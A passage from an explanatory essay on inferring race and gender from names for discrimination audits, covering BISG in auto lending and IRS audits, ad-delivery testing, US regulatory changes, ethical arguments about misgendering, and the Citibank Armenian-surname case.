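A lenders' trade group, the American Financial Services Association, commissioned a rebuttal from two economists, Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane. In *Fair Lending: Implications for the Indirect Auto Finance Market* (2014), they analysed 8.2 million car loans and also tested BISG on mortgages where the borrower's race was known. With an 80% confidence threshold, BISG identified fewer than a quarter of the Black borrowers. They argued that most of the gap in markups disappeared once they adjusted for errors in the proxy and for differences between markets and loans.

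The first finding is about people whom an 80% threshold left out. An auditor who needs only a group average does not have to use a threshold, so the low figure is weak evidence that the agencies invented a disparity.

The charge that BISG exaggerates disparities is more serious. If dealers in mostly Black districts charge borrowers of every race more, hard labels could overstate the gap between Black and White borrowers, because BISG relies partly on neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues later found such an overstatement with mortgages.

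Accurate data on race would fix that error, but lenders and regulators could still disagree about which borrowers to compare. If dealers in Black districts charge everyone more, Black borrowers as a group pay more. Whether an auditor should compare them with all White borrowers, or only with White borrowers in the same district, depends on what counts as discrimination.

The House voted in 2015 to void the CFPB's guidance, but the bill did not become law. In 2018 Congress sided with the lenders and repealed the guidance under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel agency rules by simple majority. President Trump signed the repeal, which also barred the CFPB from issuing substantially the same guidance again. The repeal did not change the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or decide whether BISG was reliable enough to detect lending discrimination.

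### Race and tax audits

Elzayn and colleagues studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had selected 780,627 for ordinary audits. They used first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate each taxpayer's probability of being Black. At least one of these was missing for 27% of the returns, and in those cases they used whatever remained.

#### Putting limits on the gap

The researchers calculated one gap by weighting. For the other, they fitted a straight line relating the audit rate to the probability of being Black, then compared the line's values at 0% and 100%.

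The invented town of Hales and Mosses shows how the two differ. A Hale has a 20% probability of belonging to group B, and 30% of Hales are in the party. A Moss has an 80% probability, and 60% of Mosses are in the party. Party membership rises by 30 points as the probability rises by 60, which is equivalent to a rise of 50 points as the probability goes from 0 to 100%. Weighting gave a gap of 18 points. The true gap is 50 points if only group membership matters, 18 if only the surname matters, and between the two if both matter and push in the same direction.

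Elzayn and colleagues proved a general version of this. In a large sample with accurate probabilities,

weighted gap = true gap − (average covariance of race and audits among people with the same probability) ÷ (variance of race)

straight-line gap = true gap + (average covariance of probability and audits among people of the same race) ÷ (variance of the probabilities)

If both covariances are positive, the weighted gap is too small and the straight-line gap is too large, so the true gap lies between them. The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability of being Black face more audits, perhaps because they have lower incomes.

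Both conditions depend on taxpayers' actual race, so Treasury staff matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both covariances were positive, and voter records from six other states gave similar results. This check makes the study much stronger evidence than an audit in which researchers assume the errors are harmless.

#### What the researchers found

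| Group | Gap in audit rate, weighting (percentage points) | Gap in audit rate, straight line (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All taxpayers | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| People claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit | 1.95 | 2.89 |
| Everyone else | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Even by the lower estimate, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 times as often as others (1.24% versus 0.43%). By the higher estimate, the ratio was 4.7. The researchers could not confirm that the higher estimate is an upper limit for people who did not claim the credit, because in the North Carolina data the true gap for that group was slightly above it.

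The Earned Income Tax Credit supports workers on low and moderate incomes, and the IRS audits people who claim it more than four times as often as other taxpayers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, but in the researchers' main breakdown that explained only about a fifth of the overall gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers. Over 70% came from differences in audit rates between Black and other claimants. The largest gap was among unmarried men who claimed dependents, where Black men's audit rate was more than four percentage points higher than other men's.

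Elzayn and colleagues then asked whether Black claimants owed more unpaid tax. The IRS learns about underpayment only on the returns it checks, so the researchers used 71,878 audits of randomly selected returns instead of ordinary audits. They divided claimants into ten groups by the amount of tax they had underreported. In every group, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants.

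The disparity came partly from what the IRS was looking for. Its main program for choosing which claimants to audit looked for people who had claimed too much in credits, for example for a child who did not qualify. In the researchers' simulations, a program with that aim selected Black claimants more often than others, while one that looked for the largest total underpayment selected them less often. The largest underpayments came from people who hid business income, and these people were disproportionately not Black. Auditing them would bring in more money, but each audit would cost more.

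Collecting race on tax forms might have revealed the disparity sooner. Without either collection or inference, nobody could have measured it across the country. The same is true of disparities in some tax benefits. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* applied BIRDiE to IRS records and found that far fewer Black and Hispanic taxpayers than White and Asian taxpayers claim the mortgage interest deduction. Differences in home ownership do not fully explain this gap.

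#### The response of the IRS

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings also suggested that it audited Black taxpayers disproportionately. He promised changes before the next filing season. He also wrote that the IRS had used inferred race only to study past audits and would not use it to select anyone for an audit.

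The IRS division that handles most audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit then cut the number it started by 53%, from 183,607 in the 2023 fiscal year to 86,521 in 2024. These figures come from *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and planned trials of two others, one of which follows the researchers' suggestion of looking at larger businesses.

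With fewer audits, fewer Black claimants are audited, but the ratio between the groups' audit rates could stay the same. The study was also not the only reason for the cut, because the Treasury had told the IRS in 2022 not to use new funding to raise audit rates for households earning under $400,000. TIGTA found that the IRS had no results yet and had set no target for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. It planned to infer race from names and addresses, so measuring whether the remedy works depends on the same kind of inference that revealed the disparity.

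### Audits that miss discrimination

Inference can exaggerate discrimination, as the lenders worried, but it can also hide it. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) examines this risk in online advertising. An advertiser may ask a platform to show a job ad to everyone in an audience, but the platform's algorithm decides who sees it and may favour one group.

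An auditor can test an ad platform's algorithm from outside by running two ads at the same time for the same audience, one that the algorithm might steer away from Black users and one that is neutral. If the first ad reaches a smaller share of Black users than the second, the auditor can rule out explanations that affect both ads equally, such as who was online. But the platform reports only totals. An auditor who does not know users' race must build the audience from people labelled Black and people labelled White, so anyone mislabelled is counted in the wrong group.

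Imana and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, labelling errors always shrink a real difference in how an algorithm treats two groups, but never create a false one. They measured these errors by applying BISG to North Carolina voters with a threshold of 50%. About half of the people BISG labelled Black were not Black, and about 14% of those it labelled White were Black.

Suppose the algorithm shows the first ad to Black users 20% less often than the neutral ad, and to everyone else 20% more often. If the auditor knew everyone's race and chose equal numbers of Black and White users, 40% of those who saw the first ad would be Black, compared with 50% for the neutral ad. With the error rates from North Carolina, people labelled Black would make up 46.7% of the first ad's viewers and 50% of the neutral ad's, so the measured gap would be 3.3 percentage points instead of 10.

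If each ad reached about 650 people, as in the researchers' smallest simulation, the 10-point gap would easily be statistically significant, but the 3.3-point gap would not. An auditor who measured the 3.3-point gap would report no evidence of bias, even though the algorithm was biased.

A larger audience or a higher threshold makes such misses less likely, but both cost money, since a higher threshold excludes people whom the auditor must replace. Imana and colleagues also devised a correction that uses labelling errors measured on similar people to estimate what the totals would have been with correct labels. In simulations, it detected bias that the uncorrected test missed, but they did not try it on real ads.

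Their proof assumes that the algorithm responds to people's actual race. A real algorithm does not have data on users' race and may respond to where they live, which BISG also uses. Labelling errors would then be correlated with who sees the ad, and the measured gap could be too large, as in the example of the lender that approves only people in a rich neighbourhood. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which inferred race sometimes understated and sometimes overstated disparities, although it could still help identify their direction.

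When labelling errors shrink gaps, a finding of discrimination is more trustworthy than a finding of no discrimination. If an audit finds a gap despite the errors, the true gap is probably larger. If it finds none, the company may be fair, or the labels may be too inaccurate to reveal a gap. A company that audits itself therefore has a reason to prefer an inaccurate tool. An auditor could reduce this incentive by reporting the smallest true gap that the audit was likely to detect, given its sample and error rates.

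Meta, the owner of Facebook, changed its ad system after the Justice Department sued it over biased delivery. It uses BISG to estimate the racial make-up of an ad's audience and adjusts delivery accordingly. Imana and colleagues say it is unclear whether Meta allows for errors in these estimates. If it doesn't, its system may correct too little of the bias.

### Whether the benefit outweighs the harm

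People whom an audit misclassifies may have a complaint even if nobody sees their label. Dong and Wang hold that every prediction of gender is illegitimate to some degree because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. They still accept that some predictions yield valid measurements of disparities, and that an illegitimate prediction can sometimes be permissible. They would allow people to impute gender only to fight discrimination, only when other reasonable means would not achieve the same benefit, and only while keeping the harm as small as possible.

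The tax study does well on a similar test for race. The researchers could not get self-reported race for the whole country, and they published only group estimates. Treasury economists did the steps that required names and gave the rest of the team anonymised results. The IRS promised to keep the probabilities away from the people and programs that choose whom to audit.

Inferring gender is harder to justify because it benefits some people and harms others. An audit that infers gender from names can reveal that an employer pays women less than men, but the tools have no label for non-binary people, so the audit cannot detect discrimination against them and may misgender them. Dong and Wang therefore want researchers to develop methods that also measure discrimination against transgender and non-binary people. Until such methods exist, finding no discrimination against women is not evidence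 that an employer treats everyone fairly.

*Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the industry's argument that such rules push lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. A lender worried about its measured disparities might indeed approve some applicants because of their race. But the tax study identified a remedy that does not use anyone's race, looking for the largest unpaid tax bills instead of the largest mistaken credits. Such a remedy may not exist in every case, but an auditor has to measure the disparity before anyone can look for one.

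The benefit also depends on whether someone acts on the result. An audit that nobody uses still classifies people, so it is harder to justify. In the United States, legal changes have made action less likely in some areas.

### US rules in late 2026

#### Credit

From 1977, the CFPB's credit regulation and its predecessors included an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for an unjustified disparity it did not intend. The CFPB removed the test in a rule published on April 22, 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that this was the first time the Bureau had held that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise liability for disparate impact. The Bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the change is part of a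 wider effort that the White House ordered in April 2025 to eliminate disparate impact from federal regulation and enforcement.

The Bureau bases its argument on the wording of the statute, reading "on the basis of" race as referring to a lender's reasons and not to the effects of its actions (KPMG, 2026). The rule does not ban inferring race, and a regulator could still use BISG as evidence that a lender discriminated deliberately. But the CFPB's 2013 warning that lenders could be liable for unintentionally unequal markups would have no basis in the current regulation.

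Fair-housing groups and two companies that test lenders for bias, BLDS and SolasAI, sued over the rule in May 2026. In the complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026), the plaintiffs predict that lenders will use such testing services less or stop using them. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on July 21, and that written arguments will continue until January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second suit in October.

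The Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact remain in force, as the CFPB notes, so National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* is too broad in reporting that banks will no longer have a legal duty to test their algorithms for accidental bias. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, and mortgage lenders already record race. The federal change matters most for car loans and other consumer credit, where auditors usually have to infer race.

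#### Insurance in Colorado

A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other characteristics. Life insurers generally do not know their applicants' race, so in September 2023 the state's insurance regulator published a draft rule that would require them to infer it with BIFSG, the version of BISG that adds first names. An insurer would then compare approval rates and prices between groups. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals would trigger further tests of the data behind it.

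A fixed cut-off like this can miss real gaps because labelling errors make them look smaller. If errors shrank gaps to 62.5% of their true size, as in the earlier example of two groups of 1,000, a true gap of seven points would measure 4.4 and the insurer would pass. Requiring every insurer to use the same method does at least stop them from choosing whichever proxy makes them look best.

#### Hiring in New York City

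New York City takes the opposite approach. Under its Local Law 144, in force since 2023, employers that screen candidates with automated tools must obtain an independent bias audit. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The city's guidance bars auditors from using inferred or imputed data for this comparison. They leave out candidates whose sex or race is unknown, and the employer must publish the number left out.

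The ban protects candidates from being misclassified, and it is workable because employers, unlike car lenders, can ask applicants to state their race and sex. But it leaves candidates who skip the question unclassified. If a tool rejects Black candidates who skipped the question more often than those who answered it, the audit will understate the disparity. Readers can tell from the published number of unknowns that this is possible, but not whether it happened.

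## Whether guessing wrongs the person classified

An audit that relies on guesses about people's gender or race can uncover discrimination and still wrong some of those people. Critics of name-based inference make three arguments that guessing wrongs people. The harm argument is that incorrect guesses harm them. The authority argument is that even a correct guess takes away their say over who they are. The classification argument is that guessing at scale entrenches rigid categories. Most of this literature concerns gender, and much of it concerns facial analysis software, so some of it may not apply to names.

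### Genderify

All three complaints came up in July 2020 over Genderify, a service that guessed gender from a name, username or email address. Its makers launched it on Product Hunt, a website that showcases new products, as a tool for marketing and customer statistics. According to The Verge's *Service that uses AI to identify gender based on names* (2020), Genderify gave "Meghan Smith" a 60.4% probability of being female but "Dr. Meghan Smith" a 75.9% probability of being male. The Register's *Someone made an AI that predicted gender from email addresses, usernames* (2020) reports that the service was over 91% confident that the company's chief operating officer, a woman named Arevik Gasparyan, was a man.

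Users were posting examples like these on July 28, and by July 30 the company had shut the service down (Synced, *AI-Powered 'Genderify' Platform Shut Down After Bias-Based Backlash*, 2020). Clark (2020) reports in *Import AI 208* that the company also deleted its Twitter account.

Genderify could easily have fixed some of its errors by stripping titles from names before looking them up, as the CFPB does. That would not have helped people who are neither men nor women, because the service had only two labels. Nor would it have answered The Verge's point that the polite way to learn people's gender is to ask them.

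Before the shutdown, a representative told The Register that other companies had sold similar guesses for six years, and asked, "have you ever heard that anybody got harmed from detecting their gender?" The representative was right about the competitors. In 2026, researchers were still testing genderize.io, which also offers only "male" and "female".

### The harm argument

1. Assigning people a gender, race or ethnicity that is not theirs injures them.
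2. Name-based tools do this regularly, and much more often to some groups than to others.
3. It is wrong to expose people to injury without a good enough reason, especially people who already suffer more than their share of it.

Gautam and colleagues distinguish harms to individuals from harms to groups. Misgendering can distress individuals, damage their autonomy and dignity, and deny them the basic respect that people owe one another. A study that sorts everyone into men and women harms non-binary people as a group by treating them as if they did not exist.

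Most of the evidence of distress concerns misgendering by people rather than by software. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) cites research linking it to lower self-esteem and a stronger sense of stigma, and *Beyond She and He* reports that transgender people associate it with anxiety, guilt and hostility. In *Risk factors to mental health challenges among the LGBTI+ community in Gaborone*, interviewees in Botswana described being hurt when relatives, neighbours and health workers misgendered them. One transgender woman said that people kept using names she did not want and that she could not object because they were on her identity card, so her recorded name distressed her even without software inferring anything from it.

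#### Misgendering by machines and by people

It is less clear whether a machine's mistake hurts as much as a person's. The most direct evidence is a small interview study, *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), in which Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham asked 13 transgender people how they would feel if software misgendered them.

Seven of the 13 said that being misgendered by a machine would be worse than being misgendered by a person. Some expected it to add to what they already put up with, which one called "death by a thousand paper cuts". Others said that they could correct a person but not a machine, or that a computer's verdict would hurt more because it would seem more objective. Three expected it to feel the same, one of them because people are responsible for designing the machine. The remaining three thought it would be better, two because they would blame poor technology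 and the third because a machine's mistakes are less intentional. The paper also lists that third person among those troubled by a computer's apparent objectivity, so the groups overlap. All 13 saw some potential for harm.

The questions were about imagined encounters with systems that analyse faces, bodies or voices. Some of the fears, such as having to pass a machine's measurement of wrists and hips, don't apply to names. The complaint that nobody can correct a machine applies at least as well to names, because people listed in a researcher's spreadsheet usually don't know there is anything to correct.

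*MisgenderMender* (2024) surveyed 33 gender-diverse people, and about a quarter had experienced misgendering in AI-generated content. Most had experienced it on social media, and some mentioned journal publications. When an AI-written biography misgenders someone, the error may come from the person's name, but it may also come from an old article.

#### Unequal errors and responsibility for them

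The survey by Lockhart and colleagues supports the second premise. Keyes anticipates the reply that every algorithm makes some mistakes, and answers that errors that fall mainly on one population are discrimination. Transgender people also face systems that treat them as exceptions almost everywhere else, so each new one adds to a burden most people do not have.

*Fairness through Feedback* (2025) argues that the people who design and deploy gender recognition have a duty to prevent misgendering, even though software has no intentions and so cannot mean to insult anyone. A company that knows its tool cannot classify some customers correctly can't call the resulting errors accidents.

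What counts as a good enough reason for guessing is harder to settle. Mohammad would weigh misgendering against the benefits of the analysis, but Gautam and colleagues object that the harm falls on people who are already marginalised, and that it is unacceptable even as a side effect of work that aims at fairness.

The harm argument depends on errors, so better tools weaken it. A better model could prevent some of the harm to Chinese women, but no improvement to a two-label tool will help non-binary people.

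### The authority argument

1. People have authority over their own gender, so others should take their word for it.
2. Guessing a person's gender from a name assigns a gender without asking.
3. Making a decision that belongs to someone else wrongs that person, even if they would have decided the same way.

The philosopher Talia Mae Bettcher defends the first premise in *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority* (2009). According to Turyn's *Gender and First-Person Authority* (2023), Bettcher rejects the idea that this authority comes from people knowing their own minds best, because people deceive themselves and a therapist or close friend sometimes understands them better. If authority came from knowledge, anyone with better evidence could overrule them.

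Bettcher bases it on autonomy instead. Suppose Aaron and Ben are on a date, and Ben starts tapping his foot. Aaron may ask whether Ben wants to go home. But he may not tell Ben that he wants to go home, even if he is right, because that is for Ben to say. A researcher who labels authors from their names also answers for them without asking.

Keyes reaches a similar conclusion from a review of 58 papers on recognising gender from faces. About 95% of them treated gender as binary, 72% as unchangeable and 60% as a matter of physiology. Training such systems on more transgender faces could make them more accurate, but they would still treat gender as something that others assign. Keyes calls a trans-inclusive version "a contradiction in terms". The findings about physiology don't apply to names, but the objection to assigning gender applies whatever evidence is used to infer it.

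#### Names that people choose

People can also use a name to tell others their gender. If Daniel becomes Danielle partly so that people will read her as a woman, a reader who does so is interpreting the name as she intended. Dong and Wang regard associations between names and gender as less harmful than the idea that bodies determine gender. But most people have names their parents chose, and a lookup table does not distinguish these from names people chose for themselves.

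#### Everyday guesses

Anybody who writes "Dear Ms Rossi" to a stranger has guessed a gender. If every such guess were a serious wrong, ordinary politeness would be wrong under the authority argument. Defenders of the argument can reply that everyday guesses are provisional. If Rossi is a man, he can write back to say so, and the writer will apologise. Dong and Wang point out that human conversation gives people many chances to contest an assumption, while software changes only when its developer decides to update it.

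This reply narrows the argument, which is strong against a guess that overrides a person's answer or gives them no chance to answer, but much weaker against a guess that is dropped as soon as the person gives their own answer.

#### Disputes about the authority itself

Philosophers disagree about how far people's authority over their gender extends. *First-Person Authority over Gender* (Woollard, 2026) builds on Bettcher's view that in trans-inclusive communities, saying "I am a woman" is a way of taking on a category rather than a report, much like claiming to be a philosopher. Such a claim can fail, but outsiders almost never know enough about a person's life to show that it has. Before the person makes the claim, outsiders can at most be justified in thinking that the category would suit them. On this account, no name-based tool could establish anyone's gender, however accurate it was.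 *Telling Gender* (Kukla and Lance, 2023) likewise argues that calling someone a man or a woman is not mainly a claim about what is true.

*The Negotiative Theory of Gender Identity and the Limits of First-Person Authority* (2017) finds problems with both versions of first-person authority. The version based on self-knowledge, for example, assumes that people know themselves more reliably than they do. Others may hold that gender depends partly on how society treats a person, so no individual can settle it alone. They could still accept Bettcher's principle as a rule about how to treat people, which is all the argument requires.

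### The classification argument

1. Name-based tools can return only the categories in their reference data, and they usually treat a person's category as fixed.
2. Repeated use of such labels makes the categories harder to escape or change.
3. The people who do not fit the categories bear most of the cost.

If these premises hold, guessing can wrong people even when no single label hurts anybody. Gautam and colleagues give an example. In 2012 two researchers published a list of people who had written language-processing papers, each labelled male or female. Other researchers were still using the list in 2020 and 2023. It includes scientists under names they have given up and with the wrong genders, and some of them have spoken publicly about the harm. A scientist who wants to correct such a record has to find everyone who holds a copy and ask them to change it.

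Keyes describes how a tool can shape the decisions around it. An architect who uses gender recognition to control access to bathrooms has little reason to design any that are open to everyone, because the system would have no function there. Keyes also found 12 studies of human-computer interaction that used gender recognition, and none acknowledged that some people are neither men nor women. This is weaker evidence that the software entrenches a binary view of gender, since researchers who already held that view may have been more willing to use it.

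Tools that infer gender from names can also slow changes in gender expectations that are already under way. Drawing on the philosopher Judith Butler, Dong and Wang describe gender as a loop in which people respond to expectations and gradually change them through their behaviour. A lookup table does not adjust as behaviour changes, so if parents begin giving a traditionally male name to girls, a table built from older births will keep labelling those girls male.

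#### Representational harm and cultural insensitivity

Gautam and colleagues use the term "representational harm" for damage caused by how a system portrays a group, such as reinforcing a stereotype or treating non-binary people as a recent phenomenon. Such portrayals can also lead to worse treatment. For example, a language system that learned the German stereotype that Kevin is a lower-class name might work less well for people called Kevin.

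They also object that much of the research assumes Western names and categories. Some people in China use English words such as Billboard or Pray as names, which a program may not recognise as names. Many cultures recognise more than two genders, so a tool with two labels imposes a foreign system on them. Gautam and colleagues call this "epistemic violence", meaning it silences or discredits what people know about themselves.

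The classification argument is the hardest of the three to test, and it is not specific to names, since a form with two boxes for gender also entrenches two categories. One more small study adds little to a practice that governments and employers already sustain, but the developer of a popular package or the owner of a large platform can make a real difference. In 2020, for example, Google removed gender labels from its image-recognition service because appearance does not reveal a person's gender, according to Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis*.

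### Four hard cases

#### A correct guess

The harm argument gives no reason to object when a table correctly labels Danielle female. The authority argument still does, though the wrong seems slight if she chose the name to express her gender and can correct the record. But users can't limit the tool to people it will classify correctly. Gautam and colleagues note that such systems count transgender people correctly only when those people conform to expectations. The same table would mislabel a woman who had kept the name Daniel, for example.

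#### A person who never learns of the label

A label can harm someone who never sees it, even though it cannot distress them. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave The Register the example of people who unknowingly miss job opportunities because a company guessed their gender wrongly and did not show them the advertisements.

Suppose instead that the label has no practical consequences. Turyn imagines that Dana meets Chris in a bar. Chris is non-binary and tells her so. Dana says "they" all evening but privately believes that Chris is a man. If Chris found out, they would be justified in resenting it, even though Dana had behaved faultlessly. Woollard's explanation is that Dana presumes to be a better judge of Chris's life than Chris is.

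Unlike Dana, who disbelieved what Chris had told her, an analyst who runs 50,000 names through a table has heard nothing to disbelieve and may never form an opinion about any one person. The only remaining wrong is the failure to ask, which matters less when asking was impossible. A company that asked customers their gender and then flagged answers that did not match their names would be acting much more like Dana, because it would be treating the name as evidence against the customer's word.

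#### A label used only in a group total

Counting 100 Leslies as 77 women does not require deciding whether any particular Leslie is a woman. Dong and Wang consider such totals less objectionable than individual labels because each prediction carries less authority in a total. They compare the totals to a woman's impression that a computer science conference is full of men, which she can reasonably form without being sure of any one person's gender.

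The total still has no category for a non-binary Leslie, so the classification argument fully applies. Gautam and colleagues reject inferring identity from names and make no exception for totals.

#### An invented name in a test set

A developer may test a language model by giving it two identical job applications, one from an invented Emily and one from an invented Greg. The model cannot misgender or overrule Emily, because she does not exist. Gautam and colleagues therefore call this use "marginally acceptable". They still worry that a test that assumes every Emily is female reinforces a folk theory about names.

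They also distinguish describing from prescribing. A researcher may report that a model associates the name Marius with the word "he", as many people do. Saying that a model should make that association sets a norm under which every man or woman with an unexpected name counts as a mistake.

### Illegitimate but sometimes valid

Dong and Wang accept most of these criticisms but deny that the criticisms make every measurement worthless. They distinguish the validity of a measurement from the legitimacy of a prediction, meaning whether the prediction deserves any authority.

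They hold that every prediction of gender is illegitimate to some degree because they understand self-determination broadly, to include having others recognise one's gender. Popular acceptance cannot make a prediction legitimate, since most people are not transgender and may accept practices that harm those who are. An illegitimate prediction should not override what people say about themselves or count as evidence against it.

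Dong and Wang borrow the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between restricting a right, which always requires justification, and violating it, which means restricting it without justification. They therefore hold that an illegitimate prediction can be permissible if its purpose is important enough and it restricts people no more than that purpose requires.

#### Two kinds of sexism

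Dong and Wang use the writer Julia Serano's distinction between traditional and oppositional sexism to explain how an illegitimate guess can support a valid measurement. Traditional sexism targets women and femininity, while oppositional sexism targets people who depart from gender norms, including transgender and non-binary people. The two can combine, as when someone despises a transgender woman for being both transgender and feminine.

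Traditional sexism often depends on how others perceive a person. A non-binary person whom a street harasser takes for a woman can suffer the same abuse as a woman, and a recruiter reading a CV may react to the gender the name suggests. Guesses about perceived gender can therefore help measure this kind of sexism. They are generally unsuitable for measuring oppositional sexism, because they are likely to miss non-binary people and are themselves an example of it.

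Dong and Wang illustrate the four combinations of legitimacy and validity with examples from employment:

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Self-reported gender, to measure a pay gap | Self-reported gender, to measure discrimination by online recruiters |
| Illegitimate | Perceived gender guessed from online photographs, to measure discrimination by online recruiters | Perceived gender guessed from online photographs, to measure a pay gap |

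Dong and Wang's table is stricter than the rest of their argument. It lists guessed gender as invalid for measuring a pay gap, although pay gaps are among the disparities auditors most want to measure. Elsewhere they recommend checking imputed results against self-reports where these exist, and an imputed pay gap that closely matched the self-reported one would pass that check.

In their case study of names, they find nothing that makes it substantially more legitimate to guess real people's gender. They think researchers can solve most of the validity problems by claiming less, for instance by measuring only "perceived gender based on name" and asking recruiters how they read the names.

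They also warn that calling imputation invalid in every case helps opponents of anti-discrimination law, as when car lenders attacked the CFPB's use of inferred race. This risk is a reason to criticize imputation carefully, but it does not show that any particular measurement was sound.

#### Who bears the cost

Dong and Wang would weigh the harm of guessing against the harm of leaving discrimination undetected. Gautam and colleagues respond to appeals to social good by asking "social good for whom?", because the people who benefit from an audit may not be the people it harms.

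Each side struggles to answer some of the people affected. Suppose an employer underpays women, does not record sex and refuses to let anyone survey the staff. Gautam and colleagues recommend asking people or using methods such as interviews. These may not be possible there, which leaves little help for an underpaid woman. Dong and Wang can offer her an estimate, but they can offer her non-binary colleague only the hope of better methods later.

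Dong and Wang's position is strongest when a researcher keeps only probabilities and publishes only totals, because no individual then receives a wrong label or has their own account of themselves overruled. The study still harms non-binary people by treating them as men or women or leaving them out. The interviews by Hamidi and colleagues cannot show how much this matters to non-binary people, because participants were responding to machines that would misgender them directly.

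### Race and ethnicity

Dong and Wang leave race for later work, though they expect many of their arguments to apply. The structure of the harm argument extends easily to race, because errors about race also vary between groups and any injuries would therefore fall unequally. But the evidence of distress described above concerns gender, and it does not show that a wrong racial label hurts in the same way or to the same degree.

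The authority argument applies only partly to ancestry and race. People can be wrong about where their great-grandparents came from, and claiming a different origin does not change it. Race also depends heavily on how others treat a person. Dong and Wang cite research that recommends using perceived race to study racial profiling and self-identified race for public health statistics. Woollard's account, on which a successful claim makes a person the gender they claim, therefore has no straightforward equivalent for ancestry or race.

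It fits religion better, because a person's faith depends on conviction. Somebody named Mohammed may be a devout Muslim, an atheist or a Christian convert, and anyone who uses a tool to label him Muslim is answering a question that is his to answer. Bettcher's concern for privacy also applies, since she holds that others are not entitled to pry into people's attitudes or disclose them without permission. That would cover religious belief even when the guess is right.

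The classification argument is at least as strong for race as for gender, because a tool built on American data applies American racial categories in countries where they may make little sense.

Greater accuracy may also increase harm. For persecuted ethnic and religious groups, the main danger is being identified correctly, although Gautam and colleagues list threats to these groups' safety among the harms that errors cause. Dong and Wang imagine an oppressive state that uses an algorithm to correctly identify the people it wants to mistreat. Each improvement in accuracy would help such a state find more of them.

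## Credit, hiring and other decisions that turn on a name

Correctly identifying people from their names can harm them even where the state is not oppressive. For about seven years, staff at the American bank Citibank used surnames to identify credit card applicants of Armenian descent, and often rejected them.

### Citibank and Armenian surnames

The case concerned cards that Citibank issues for retailers such as Home Depot and Best Buy. Employees reviewed some applications by hand. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) describes how, from at least 2015 through 2021, they gave extra scrutiny to applicants whose surnames ended in -ian or -yan, as many Armenian surnames do, especially if the applicant lived in or near Glendale, California. About 15% of Armenian Americans live in that city, according to the CFPB's announcement of the order. Employees refused many of these applicants. They offered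 others worse terms, demanded proof of income, blocked their accounts or referred them to the fraud unit.

The employees believed that such applicants would run up large bills and then leave the country or otherwise fail to pay. Some called them "Armenian bad guys". The bank penalised staff who failed to spot and refuse an applicant with one of these surnames and a Glendale address. The penalty could affect their pay and their authority to approve cards.

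Supervisors and trainers told staff not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines, but some did. In 2016 an employee who was about to decline someone for "possible credit abuse/YAN" asked a colleague for "some reasons I can use". The colleague suggested several, and the employee recorded "possible credit abuse". In 2018 another employee asked managers how to document such refusals, since the bank could not tell customers that it was declining them for living in Glendale. Lenders must give applicants the real reasons for a refusal, so the invented reasons were a separate violation, and they left applicants with no way of knowing why they had been refused.

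The CFPB's statistical analysis also found that the bank refused applicants with these surnames more often than similar applicants with other surnames, by a margin too large to be chance. The analysts did not need BISG because staff were reacting to the spelling of the surname itself.

Citibank agreed to pay a $24.5 million penalty and $1.4 million in redress, without admitting or denying the findings. The CFPB's enforcement chief, Eric Halperin, said the cover-up justified a penalty so much larger than the redress, Banking Dive reported. The bank said in its defence that a few employees had acted improperly while trying to stop "a well-documented Armenian fraud ring". It apologised to anyone they had treated unfairly, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB ends consent order against Citibank over Armenian discrimination allegations* (2025).

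Even if the ring existed, the surname was a poor way to find its members. Suppose 10,000 people with such surnames applied and 50 of them belonged to the ring. Refusing all of them would stop the 50 but also turn away 9,950 honest people, or 199 for each fraudster.

The order was due to run until November 2028, but the CFPB, under new leadership, ended it on October 16, 2025. The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) says Citibank had met "certain obligations", including both payments, and waives any alleged failure to comply with the rest. ANCA-WR (2025), an Armenian American campaign group, condemned the decision. Eight members of Congress demanded an explanation in a letter to the CFPB (Office of Senator Schiff, *Letter to CFPB on Citi Discrimination*, 2026).

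The CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, replied in May 2026. According to Banking Dive, he blamed "rogue conduct by a few underwriters at one location" and said that Citibank had dismissed them when it learned of the conduct in July 2020, and that no statistical analysis could detect the effect. This contradicts the original order, which describes supervisors and trainers who told staff to conceal the practice, conduct that lasted into 2021, and statistically significant disparities. But the order does not give the size of the disparities, and no court tested them because the case was settled.

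### How little code the rule would need

Employees applied the rule themselves, without software that guessed anyone's ethnicity. A programmer could automate it in one line:

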